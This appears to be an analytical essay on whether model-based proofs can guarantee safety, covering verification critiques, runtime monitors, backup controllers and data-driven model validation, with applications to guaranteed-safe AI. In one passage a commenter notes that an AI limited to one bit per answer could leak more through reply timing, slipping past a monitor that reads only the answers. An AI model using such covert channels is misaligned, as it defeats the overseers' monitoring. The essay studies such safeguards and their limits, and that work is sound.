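The second premise does not require the model to be complete, and Smith stresses that every model leaves things out. A model for calculating drug doses includes the patient's weight and ignores the patient's taste in music. That omission does not make the model inadequate, because the model allows patients with any taste in music and the dose affects them all the same way. Leaving out a kidney disease that slows the removal of the drug would make it inadequate, because the model would then exclude drug levels that real patients reach. Smith draws a similar distinction when he says that all models differ from the world in countless ways, but that the early-warning system's model differed in a way that mattered. So the common remark that all models are wrong does not show that all models are inadequate.

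The premise is stronger than strictly necessary, since a real system can do something its model leaves out without causing harm. It is enough for the model to include every unsafe thing the real system can do, or R ∩ U ⊆ M. But this weaker condition cannot serve as a premise. The verifier has already shown that M contains nothing unsafe, so the condition holds only if the real system can do nothing unsafe, which is the conclusion the modeler wanted to reach.

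In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 column for mathematicians, the logician Jon Barwise treated the dispute over Fetzer as a special case of an old puzzle about how mathematics applies to anything physical. Theorems about a model describe the world to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise called the failure to distinguish a model from the thing modeled the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought Fetzer's opponents sometimes committed it.

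In the column, Barwise quoted Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, as saying that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words were ambiguous. Hoare's claim can be true if the environment is a mathematical model of the machine's surroundings, but Fetzer's objection applies if it is the room with the computer in it.

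### Behavior that nobody has observed

The third and fourth premises were treated most fully in the earth sciences, where governments were using computer models to decide questions such as where to bury nuclear waste. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, and natural systems are never closed.

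Their first example is the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because their mother has died. The sentence described the speaker's intention correctly but left out circumstances that could override it.

Groundwater models are open in a similar way. Geologists measure properties such as porosity on small samples and apply the results to blocks of rock that may be kilometers wide. The measurements also depend on assumptions, such as how an instrument responds to different minerals. If a model disagrees with observations, the modeler may not know which assumption was wrong. Even a model that agrees with them may contain two errors that cancel out, or a different model might fit equally well.

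Oreskes and colleagues also point out that it is a fallacy to conclude that a model is true because scientists observe what it implies. A good fit to past data also does not guarantee a good fit later. They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened afterwards, and none of the five models had predicted accurately.

These were forecasting models, so not all of the criticism applies to bounds. A modeler computing a bound can use a range for a rock's porosity if the value is uncertain, and can allow the behaviors of both models if two rival models fit the same data. Past forecasting errors do not show that a suitably wide bound would have failed.

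The logical point still applies to bounds, because even if every observation so far lies inside M, the next one may lie outside it. Oreskes and colleagues report that forecasts typically failed because the modelers had misconceived the system or had not anticipated a large change in it, such as a change in climate. Either mistake may also lead a modeler to set a bound that excludes real behavior.

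Data can raise confidence in a model without proving it adequate. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and say it comes in degrees. When public safety is at stake, they want modelers to show how closely a model matches the world and where it stops matching. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists still disagreed about validating models, with some calling it essential and others impossible. Both groups can be right if the first means testing a model and the second means proving it adequate.

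Omohundro's reply for artificial systems is that engineers can design them so that people can verify them, which a geologist cannot do with natural systems. Engineers can build a machine that fits the model instead of widening the model to cover the machine. Barwise likewise thought that people could be reasonably certain of a model of something they had built and understood well, such as a particular computer.

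This makes adequacy easier to believe, but adequacy remains an empirical claim. Dickson asks how the buyer of a provably safe DNA synthesizer would know that the machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring, no manufacturing defects and no hidden back door. Dickson concludes that such proofs would also need intensive, continuing physical inspections.

Good design also does not limit what the system might affect elsewhere. A commenter under Dickson's post compared two goals for a piece of software. Proving that the software resists attack mainly requires a model of the software, but proving that it never sets off an unknown bug in some database server on the internet requires a model of every system it might contact. The commenter expected the same problem to be much harder in biology, since a database server is also software and has exactly defined behavior.

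### The argument applied to AI

Dickson's first objection to guaranteed-safe AI applies Smith and Fetzer's argument that mathematical proofs work on systems of symbols and not on the world. His main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs. They had no proof that the lander would reach the surface safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

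Dickson concludes from this that we can expect, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior in the physical world over short periods. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that a proof about software does not cover the rest of a spacecraft. The engineers had not tried to bound how those other parts would behave, so the example cannot show how well such a bound would have worked.

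Proponents object that Dickson attacks a demand for exact prediction that they do not make. Several of Dickson's arguments rest on that demand, including those about simulating an entire human body and collecting complete data on its starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues had already written that a world model need not be complete and that its predictions "need not necessarily be precise". Ammann's temperature and virus examples answer this part of Dickson's case well, at least in principle.

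In writing of "rough approximations," Dickson also overlooks that an over-approximation errs only by including too much, so a bound proved from it holds for the real system too.

But the objection doesn't affect the numbered argument, because none of the argument's premises is about precision. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 is much less precise than a forecast of 12, but it is just as empirical, because someone still has to know what could heat the object.

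Another commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on the probability of harm rather than requiring a failure rate of zero. Dickson replied that the most serious threats would need bounds very close to zero anyway. A 1% chance that a synthesizer will make a dangerous pathogen is not reassuring when people are deliberately searching for ways to make it do so. Dickson also suspected that proving a weak bound would take nearly as much modeling as proving a strong one, and invited counterexamples. The following-distance rule is a counterexample in a simple setting, because a bound that assumes the car ahead brakes very hard needs no more equations than one that assumes it brakes typically. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for pathogens.

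Hatfield-Dodds makes the general critique that having a world model, a specification and a verifier does not solve the safety problem. "You've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds is not hostile to the methods, having created Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks a stated rule. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that people skip building a world model and spend the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

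Threat modeling also depends on knowledge of what could go wrong and, as Dalrymple and colleagues say of every strategy, on assumptions about the world. So the fact that bounding replaces one question about the world with another is not enough reason to reject it. It matters whether the new question is easier to answer. With the following-distance rule, an engineer can ask how hard other cars brake instead of whether a car is safe, and can measure the answer on a test track. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, the corresponding question is what all of them might do with its advice, which is hardly easier to answer than whether the chatbot is safe.

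### Starting from fundamental physics

The most ambitious response to the argument is to derive the world model from physical law. If modelers can prove that their model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics, its adequacy depends on some of the best-tested theories in science rather than on an engineer's opinion about brakes or fans.

Omohundro replied to Dickson by citing a paper by the physicist Sean Carroll on the physics underlying everyday life. Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity completely describe the physical phenomena of everyday experience. In Omohundro's summary, the claim excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe, and covers energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the same paper and add that the specification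 should also require the system to stay within the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate.

These theories are still empirical, so the third premise applies to them. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that nobody knows the limitations of an empirical law. But a theory that has passed extremely precise tests is far less doubtful than a guess about how hard people brake. If physics were the only assumption, the fifth premise would still be true but would hardly matter.

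The practical difficulty is extending a proof from particles to objects of ordinary size. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense and suggest building it in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Commenters on Omohundro's reply disagreed about whether science already has such layers. One argued that physicists know what they leave out at each step and why they can. Another answered that the simplifications vary by application and that scientists choose them by looking at larger-scale experiments. This commenter thought that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under high pressure. If that is right, the layers depend on the kind of empirical judgment that the derivation was supposed to replace.

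Even unlimited computation would leave another problem. Let P be the set of all behaviors that physical law allows. Experiments give excellent reason to believe R ⊆ P, so if the modelers could prove P ⊆ M, adequacy (R ⊆ M) would follow. But P includes fans that break, cargo that falls off trucks and cars that crash, since none of these violates a law of physics. The verifier could prove almost nothing useful about a model that contained all of P, because the model would contain every physically possible unsafe behavior.

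To get a useful bound, the modelers have to restrict P. They can specify a set S of starting conditions and a set B of boundary conditions, which describe what may enter the modeled region from outside, and then consider only the behaviors that physics allows given S and B. The real system's behavior is certain to be among these only if the system starts in S and nothing outside B reaches it. For the double pendulum, S includes only states in which the rods are at rest, and B excludes anyone pushing them, although no physical law forbids a push.

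Dalrymple and colleagues concede in their footnote about toxic molecules that modelers must infer both starting and boundary conditions from data and observations, using cautious methods that allow for Knightian uncertainty. Dickson complains that the paper leaves this in a footnote, although obtaining such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modeling a real system. Ammann answers that a bound needs only a range of starting conditions, which reduces the work of obtaining data but does not eliminate it.

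Of the three kinds of assumption, physics can largely settle the dynamics assumption. It can also supply a complete list of variables for the modeled region, because a description of every particle on the road includes the particles of the loose cargo. The parameter-range assumption remains, and it now includes much of what the state-space assumption covered. For example, whether anyone tied the cargo down properly becomes a question about starting conditions.

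### What a conditional proof is worth

A conditional proof is still useful. If the verifier has proved that nothing in the model is unsafe, an unsafe outcome can occur only if the model is inadequate, so the probability of an unsafe outcome is no greater than the probability that the model is inadequate. An engineer who is certain of the proof and 98% confident that the model is adequate can put the risk at 2% or less. The proof does not supply the 98%, but without the proof, even an engineer with complete confidence in the model would know little about whether the system is safe.

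Barwise describes a related reply to Fetzer by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young. They saw verification as a physical science that aimed at highly accurate prediction, so they did not consider the lack of mathematical certainty an objection. John Dobson and Brian Randell, also replying to Fetzer, said that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible. This falls short of showing that a program is correct, but it is useful to anyone who has to find the remaining errors.

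Paulson, who works on verification, thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing. Gerwin Klein told Paulson what still needs testing in seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions. The list includes code the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof does not cover, the system's timing, and whether its interface does what the designers intended. The list would be much longer for an unverified kernel.

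Smith, too, thought such proofs very useful, because trying to write one forces people to make their model explicit and often exposes bugs, but he objected to treating them as a replacement for experience in real use. Only a nuclear war could have fully tested the missile defense system that the United States was then planning.

Every such proof depends on assumptions about the world, but some assumptions are more doubtful than others. Bevier and colleagues argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference does not matter. Barwise agreed that models of computers are better than most, but thought the solar system was easy to model compared with the people who use a computer. Their beliefs about the program affect what they do with it, and many faults that appear in use come from situations the designers did not anticipate. An assumption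 about how air traffic controllers behave is much more likely to fail than one about how logic gates behave.

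## The case for stating the assumptions and monitoring them in operation

Engineers who build safety-critical systems can accept the critics' argument and still want the proof. They think a guarantee may have conditions if these are few, written down, and checked by instruments while the system runs. Then, if the model stops matching the world, a person or machine can act before anyone gets hurt.

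### The machine and its environment

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the logic of this position in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), a paper on how to state what a computer system is for. They separate the machine (a computer and its program) from the environment (the part of the world the customer wants to change). Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. For example, a passenger wants a lift to stop level with the floor and does not care about the variables in its program.

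Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, condenses the scheme into the formula E, S ⊢ R:

- R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A safety specification is a requirement in this sense.
- S is the machine's specification, which covers only the signals that pass between the machine and the environment.
- E contains the domain assumptions, which are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.

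The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, with no further knowledge of the environment. If the derivation needs another fact, someone must add it to E, where others can question it.

Jackson's example is a lift rising toward a floor. E includes the facts that a sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. S requires the machine to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. If the machine reacts at once, the lift stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. But if wear lets the lift rise 12 inches instead of 8, it stops almost 4 inches above the floor, even though the machine has met its specification.

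Writing an assumption down also lets engineers challenge it. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a method in which they suppose that an assumption is false and look for events that would make it so. In one example, a handbrake is designed to release when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so the handbrake could release when the driver has not pressed the accelerator.

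The method still depends on somebody thinking of the air conditioning, just as somebody had to think of the fallen cargo.

### The Warsaw runway accident

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing one of the six crew members and one of the 64 passengers. Jackson used the accident as an example of a wrong domain assumption. As van Lamsweerde states it, the assumption was that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. That is false when a tire aquaplanes, or slides on a film of water.

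The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) published in transcription, describes a more complicated system. The aircraft had three ways to slow down, and each worked only under certain conditions:

- The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings, needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust, needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears.
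- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed the wheels on both main landing gears to be turning fast enough.

Other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind near the runway, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, but the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. In between, the crew tried the wheel brakes and selected full reverse thrust, and neither worked. They had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

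Only 1,275 m of runway remained when the left gear touched down. From then, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully, the wheel brakes took about four to start working, and the reversers took five to reach full power. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots.

In Jackson's terms, R required the reversers to be available whenever the aircraft was on the runway and locked whenever it was flying. Under S, the machine unlocked them when both shock absorbers were compressed. To derive R from S, the designers needed an assumption in E that both absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway. That assumption was false for nine seconds, while the aircraft rolled on one main gear. Aquaplaning weakened the braking later, so van Lamsweerde's version of the assumption explains only part of what happened.

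The false assumption was only part of the cause. The investigators mainly blamed the crew, who landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and did not abort the landing. They listed the design of the braking system as a factor that affected the crew's actions. They reported no software fault, and the braking system appears to have done what its designers specified.

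### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Once an engineer has written the assumptions down, a runtime monitor can check them. In many systems, people write the monitor by hand, and it may check the wrong thing. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the verified model, so that a proof connects the monitor to the model.

They illustrate the method with a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m liters and currently contains x. A controller sets the net flow f, in liters per second, and will set it again after at most ε seconds. In the model, the controller can choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, and the level then changes at exactly that rate. In ε seconds the tank can gain at most m − x liters, which is the room left, so it never overflows in the model.

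The monitor comes from the same model in four steps:

1. Prove that every run of the model that starts at a safe level stays at safe levels.
2. Take two successive observations and ask whether the model has any run that leads from the earlier one to the later one.
3. Use the rules of the logic to turn that question into arithmetic, with no equations of motion left to solve. For the tank, the arithmetic checks that f was within its limits, that the time t since the last decision was at most ε, that neither level is negative, and that the new level equals x + ft.
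4. While the tank operates, put the measured values into the arithmetic.

A theorem prover carries out the third step and proves that any pair of observations that passes the test fits the model. As Strauss and Mitsch explain in applying the method to driving, the safety proof then covers the later state, because the verified model could have reached it.

Suppose the tank holds 100 liters and contains 95, and every 10 seconds its controller may set the inflow to at most 0.5 liters per second. If it sets the flow to 0.3, the level should be 98 after 10 seconds. A reading of 99 is still safe, but the model rules it out at that flow. Water is coming in from a source the model leaves out, perhaps a leaking valve, so the proof no longer applies. The monitor can raise an alarm while the tank still has room for another liter.

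Real gauges are never exact, so a usable model also has to allow for some error in the readings and the flow, or the alarm would go off constantly. If the modeler allows too much error, a slow leak will go undetected.

Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors together. One checks the controller's decision before it takes effect, another checks whether the physical response fits the model, and a third checks whether the system will stay safe until the next cycle. A bad decision is the easiest problem to fix because the fallback can replace it before any valve moves, while a leak can be detected only from its effects, after it has started.

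To believe that a model is adequate, people have to believe that it covers everything the real system could ever do. Monitoring lets them rely on a narrower claim, that the current run has stayed inside the model so far, which measurements can show to within the accuracy of the sensors. The next reading may still fall outside the model, so the system also needs a safe fallback for that case.

### Handing over to a backup controller

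In a simplex architecture, a simple backup controller can take over from a more capable one. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Purdue University's lecture slides *Using simplicity to control complexity* give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary controller based on that of the older 747.

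Let K be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup would keep the system safe from then on. The safety argument has two parts:

- Before deployment, engineers prove that the backup never lets the system reach an unsafe state if it takes over anywhere in K.
- During operation, a check confirms before each step that the main controller's next action will leave the system in K.

If the check fails, the backup takes over while the system is still in K. The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller makes its choices, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyze. The following-distance rule works similarly, with braking as the backup.

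Simplex monitors traditionally check the main controller's actions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors do this and also check the rest of the model, including the physics. Checking the physics matters because a leak or a worn brake can cause the backup controller's plans to fail as well as the main controller's.

This arrangement also answers part of Dickson's complaint that guarantees about AI systems in the physical world would hold only for short periods. Ammann describes a version called black-box simplex, in which the verifier has to check only about two steps ahead and the backup's proof covers everything after that. A short horizon makes each check easier but leaves less time to complete the next one. Ammann calls it an open question how far ahead anyone can verify that a system will remain safe or recoverable.

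Much depends on whether the system has a safe state to return to. A water tank can close its inlet and a car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup has to be able to fly and land it.

### When a monitor can rescue a guarantee

A monitor can preserve a guarantee only if a violated assumption affects something the system measures. The monitor must also detect the violation while the system is still in a state from which the backup is safe.

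A monitor that checks only the positions and speeds of the two cars cannot detect fallen cargo, because both cars move as the model allows until one of them hits the cargo. An omitted cause is easier to detect when it disturbs a measured variable, as the leak in the tank did. Some stated assumptions are also hard to monitor. For example, a car with weakened brakes moves normally on a clear road because the driver is not using them.

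An instrument may also measure something other than what people think it measures. Jackson mentions the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. A commenter on Ammann's post raised a similar problem with limiting an AI to one bit of information per answer. The AI might convey more by varying how long it takes to reply, which a monitor that reads only the answers would miss.

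The two cars from the earlier example show how little time there may be. Both are travelling at 30 m/s, 58 m apart, and the proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Suppose it has unusually good tires and brakes at 10 m/s². It stops in 45 m, so the rear car has 103 m to stop. If the rear car uses its full response time of 0.5 s, it needs about 115 m and crashes.

Now suppose the rear car has a monitor that measures the front car's braking and triggers an emergency brake when the rate exceeds 8 m/s². Let τ be the time in seconds between the start of the front car's braking and the start of the rear car's. If the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² until then, its total stopping distance in meters is

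30τ + 1.5τ² + (30 + 3τ)²/10.

This is less than 103 m only if τ is below about 0.27 s. Suppose the monitor needs two readings after the front car starts to brake, and the emergency brake takes another 0.1 s to act. With a reading every 0.1 s, τ can be as long as 0.3 s, in which case the rear car hits the front car at about 4 m/s. With a reading every 0.05 s, τ is at most 0.2 s, and the rear car stops about 3 m short.

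If the front car slows at more than about 14 m/s², for example because it hits a wall, no monitor is fast enough, because the rear car needs 90 m to stop even if it brakes at the same instant. Mitsch and Platzer point out more generally that a guarantee is impossible unless someone assumes a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model and leaves enough margin for it. Without such a limit, their fallback still starts as soon as the monitor detects a problem, but they promise only a best effort.

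In the model in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the system can recover from a physical deviation if the fallback acts as soon as the violation starts. A real monitor takes readings at intervals, so it may detect the violation up to one interval late, and the safety margin has to cover that delay.

At Warsaw, a monitor might have detected the problem during the nine seconds when the aircraft was on one main gear. The right shock absorber was compressed, the nose gear was down after three seconds, and the radio altimeter showed at most two feet, but the left shock absorber had not registered contact. The backup would have been to take off again, and the accident report faults the crew for trying only to brake at that stage. But the aircraft used more than 80 m of runway each second, so a late warning could have been useless or even dangerous.

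The backup's safety also depends on a model. All the figures for the emergency brake assume that it slows the car at 5 m/s². If the brakes have overheated and slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs 150 m to stop, even with an instant reaction. Engineers can test the brakes before the car goes on sale, but those tests don't show how well the brakes will work on a particular day.

The benefit can still be large. If the monitor and backup would rescue the system in nine out of ten violations, the earlier engineer's 2% limit on the risk falls to 0.2%. But "nine out of ten" is another judgment about the world, and it is too optimistic if one cause, such as ice, can make both the main model and the backup fail.

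### Guards with simpler models

The water tank's controller reads the level from a gauge, but a self-driving car has to build its model of the road as it drives, using machine learning to interpret its cameras and other sensors. Engineers can add a guard that tests each proposed action on this model and blocks the unsafe ones. But if the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving into that person, even if it has been perfectly verified.

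For this reason, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guards that use a different model, simple enough for engineers to justify. It gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The braking system needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how vehicles move. Engineers can provide strong evidence that it works within a narrow domain, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

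Such a guard is crude. It can brake unnecessarily, or brake hard when slowing gently a little earlier would have been enough. It does nothing about other kinds of danger, and its sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision, which is outside the guard's model because the model covers only what is in front of the car.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a third system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake, which cannot identify the object, would stop the car abruptly when the car got close. The intermediate system would treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes in good time. This system also uses machine learning, so nobody can fully vouch for it, but it is only meant to make emergency stops less frequent, and safety still depends on the emergency brake.

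A car could also have several emergency systems, such as one for highways and another for city traffic, with a selector to choose between them. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognize the type of road. This is easier than understanding the whole scene, but the car's safety would depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that it is hard to show how much safety a set of different systems adds in any particular case. They find guards harder to design for general-purpose AI because developers do not know where people will use it and so cannot list the dangers in advance.

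Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that world models learned from data can be very good at predicting what will happen next, but that developers usually leave safety limits and operating assumptions outside them. A learned model might associate poor visibility with more collisions without representing how safety changes when visibility gets worse during a drive. In Zou's view, a vehicle has to keep checking whether the conditions of its approval still hold and work out what any change means for safe driving. Good predictions are not enough for this, because a monitor can't check limits that nobody has stated.

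### Does a guarantee need a monitor?

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but added that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is correct if the guarantee is unconditional, because there is no reason to monitor a system if you are certain it will always behave as the model allows.

A conditional guarantee gives people a reason to monitor, because it specifies which conditions to watch. Ammann presents the monitor as a further layer of defense in case the model contains errors that matter for safety. The objection is more damaging to the word "guaranteed". In the same discussion, a commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI said the name is a misnomer if the approach only adds layers of protection that each have holes.

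Monitoring also cannot remove every assumption. The monitor relies on its sensors, and the backup relies on its own model. Engineers could monitor those as well, but the new monitor would have assumptions of its own. At some point they have to accept some assumptions that nothing checks.

Another argument in that discussion for the proofs is that they limit where errors can arise. If every component and every connection between components has a guarantee, the remaining errors come from gaps between the model and the world, or between the specification and what people need. In Jackson's formula, suppose the requirement R follows from the environment assumptions E and the specification S, but R turns out to be false. Then either the machine did not do what S required or something in E was wrong. If engineers have also proved that the program meets S, and the hardware works, the fault must be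 in E. If R held and people were harmed anyway, R left out something they cared about.

Stating the assumptions helps anyone investigating a failure, and a monitor's records can narrow the search further by showing when the system first departed from the model. It also helps engineers decide where to focus their effort before a failure. But an error confined to the assumptions can still be large, as Dickson's Mars example shows.

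## The case that data can support the assumptions

A monitor checks a model while the system is running, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether to run it. Engineers who build models from data think measurements can support that decision. They accept that nobody can prove a model adequate, but they don't think expert opinion is the only alternative.

No proof could show that every car on the road brakes at 8 m/s² or less. A thousand measurements below 8 would still support the claim, and one reliable measurement of 9 would refute it. How much support measurements give depends heavily on how rare a failure has to be.

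### Refuting a model with measurements

Control engineers have a precise version of this idea, called model invalidation. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, developed it for robust control, in which an engineer designs one controller for a set of possible systems. (This is Roy Smith, not the critic of program proofs.) Their models allow for noise in the signals and for perturbations, which are errors of limited size in the equations. After an experiment, the engineer checks whether any noise and perturbation within the model's limits could have produced exactly the recorded data. If none could, the model is wrong. Otherwise the model is consistent with that experiment, but there may be others, "as yet unperformed, which will invalidate the model". Their test used the frequencies in a signal, and Poolla and colleagues extended it in 1994 to measurements at successive moments.

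Suppose a model of a car assumes that the brakes produce 0.1 m/s² of deceleration per bar of pressure, to within 10%, and that the sensor measuring it is wrong by at most 0.2 m/s². At 60 bar, the brakes should deliver between 5.4 and 6.6 m/s², so the sensor should read between 5.2 and 6.8. A reading of 7 would refute the model, but a reading of 6.5 would not, because it could come from brakes 5% stronger than expected and a sensor reading 0.2 too high, or from brakes about 8% stronger and a perfect sensor.

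The single reading doesn't show which explanation is right, and the answer matters at other pressures. At 100 bar, a 10% error in the brakes amounts to 1 m/s², while the sensor error is still at most 0.2 m/s². Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to separate the two effects. Here, they could read the sensor while the car stands still, when any deceleration it shows must be sensor error.

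Adequacy, as defined earlier, requires every real behavior to be a behavior of the model from start to finish. *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) defines a weaker relation that is enough for many safety specifications. A model is reachset conformant if, for every input and at every moment, it can produce every output that the real system can produce at that moment. If such a model can never produce an unsafe output, the real system can't either.

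They use an example to show how weak the relation is. The real system's output swings between −0.5 and 0.5. In the model, the output can start anywhere between −1 and 1 but never changes. The model contains none of the real system's behaviors, yet at each moment its range of possible outputs includes every real output. A proof that the model's output never reaches 2 therefore also holds for the real system, but a proof that the output never changes does not.

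Roehm and colleagues, most of whom worked at the engineering company Bosch, say that nobody can formally show conformance for a real system in practice, because it is too complex for the necessary calculations. Engineers can instead search for counterexamples by running the system, measuring its output and comparing the measurement with the model's range. Since instruments are inexact, a measurement counts against the model only if every value within the instrument's margin of error lies outside the range. Such a refutation is sound if the stated margin of error is correct.

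### Enlarging the model to fit the data

An engineer whose model fails such a test can enlarge the model's uncertainty so that its range includes all the measurements. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes an existing method that does this step by step. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate the necessary enlargement directly, while keeping the range as small as they can.

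One test used a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the pendulum in the model. The method keeps the wrong length and adds uncertainty to the forces, the motion and the measurements until the model can account for every recorded swing. The bound can still hold even though the model's equations are wrong, because the added uncertainty makes it wider.

This works only if the modeler has put uncertainty in the right places. One version of the pendulum model computes the angle after each step exactly from the previous angle and speed. If a recorded step breaks that rule, no amount of uncertainty about the force can explain it, and the calculation has no solution. The modeler then has to add uncertainty to the rule or change it. Data can therefore refute a dynamics assumption as well as a parameter range. A missing variable is harder to detect, for the same reason as with a monitor, and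 it can be detected only if its effects appear during the tests.

*Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) describes software that checks whether a model includes every measurement of the real system. If it does, engineers can transfer verification results to "all previous observations". People who rely on a bound also care whether it holds for the next observation, and judging that requires statistics.

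### What a run of successes shows

If a system's trials are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least ε, that chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. After n successes in a row, an engineer can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, that p is below ε. For 95% confidence, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), which is about 3/ε when ε is small.

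| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed for 95% confidence | Successes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

A confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of ε or more would pass all the trials at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose a company has 100 designs, of which 99 fail once in 1,000 trials on average and one never fails. If it tests each design 2,995 times, about five of the bad designs will pass along with the good one, so about 83% of the designs that pass will be bad. To calculate the probability that a system is safe, someone also has to estimate how likely it was to be safe before the tests.

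The same calculation can support a parameter range. Suppose engineers choose n cars at random, measure how hard each can brake, and use the highest result as the limit B in the following-distance rule. B is too low if more than one car in 1,000 can brake harder than B. That happens only if the sample includes none of the hardest-braking 0.1% of cars, and the chance of this is 0.999ⁿ. With 2,995 cars, the engineers can be 95% confident, without any theory of brakes or tires, that at most one car in 1,000 can brake harder than B.

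Lützow and colleagues use a more general result, which applies to models in which engineers fit several limits to the data together. With d fitted limits and n recorded runs, the model will on average cover at least 1 − d/(n + 1) of new runs. There is also a formula for confidence, which reduces to the one above when d is 1. For a pendulum with five fitted limits, 500 recorded swings are enough to conclude, with confidence above 99.9999%, that the model covers at least 95% of new swings. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 swings.

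The result was checked by fitting the model to 2,400 simulated data sets. The formula guarantees a level of coverage with 99% confidence, so it permits up to 24 of these fits to fall below that level, and only five did. This is much better than an expert's unsupported opinion, though a model that misses 2% of swings would not be acceptable for an aircraft.

### Very rare failures

Regulators often require much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

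In the same year, Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the system handles ten inputs a second, it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see its first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

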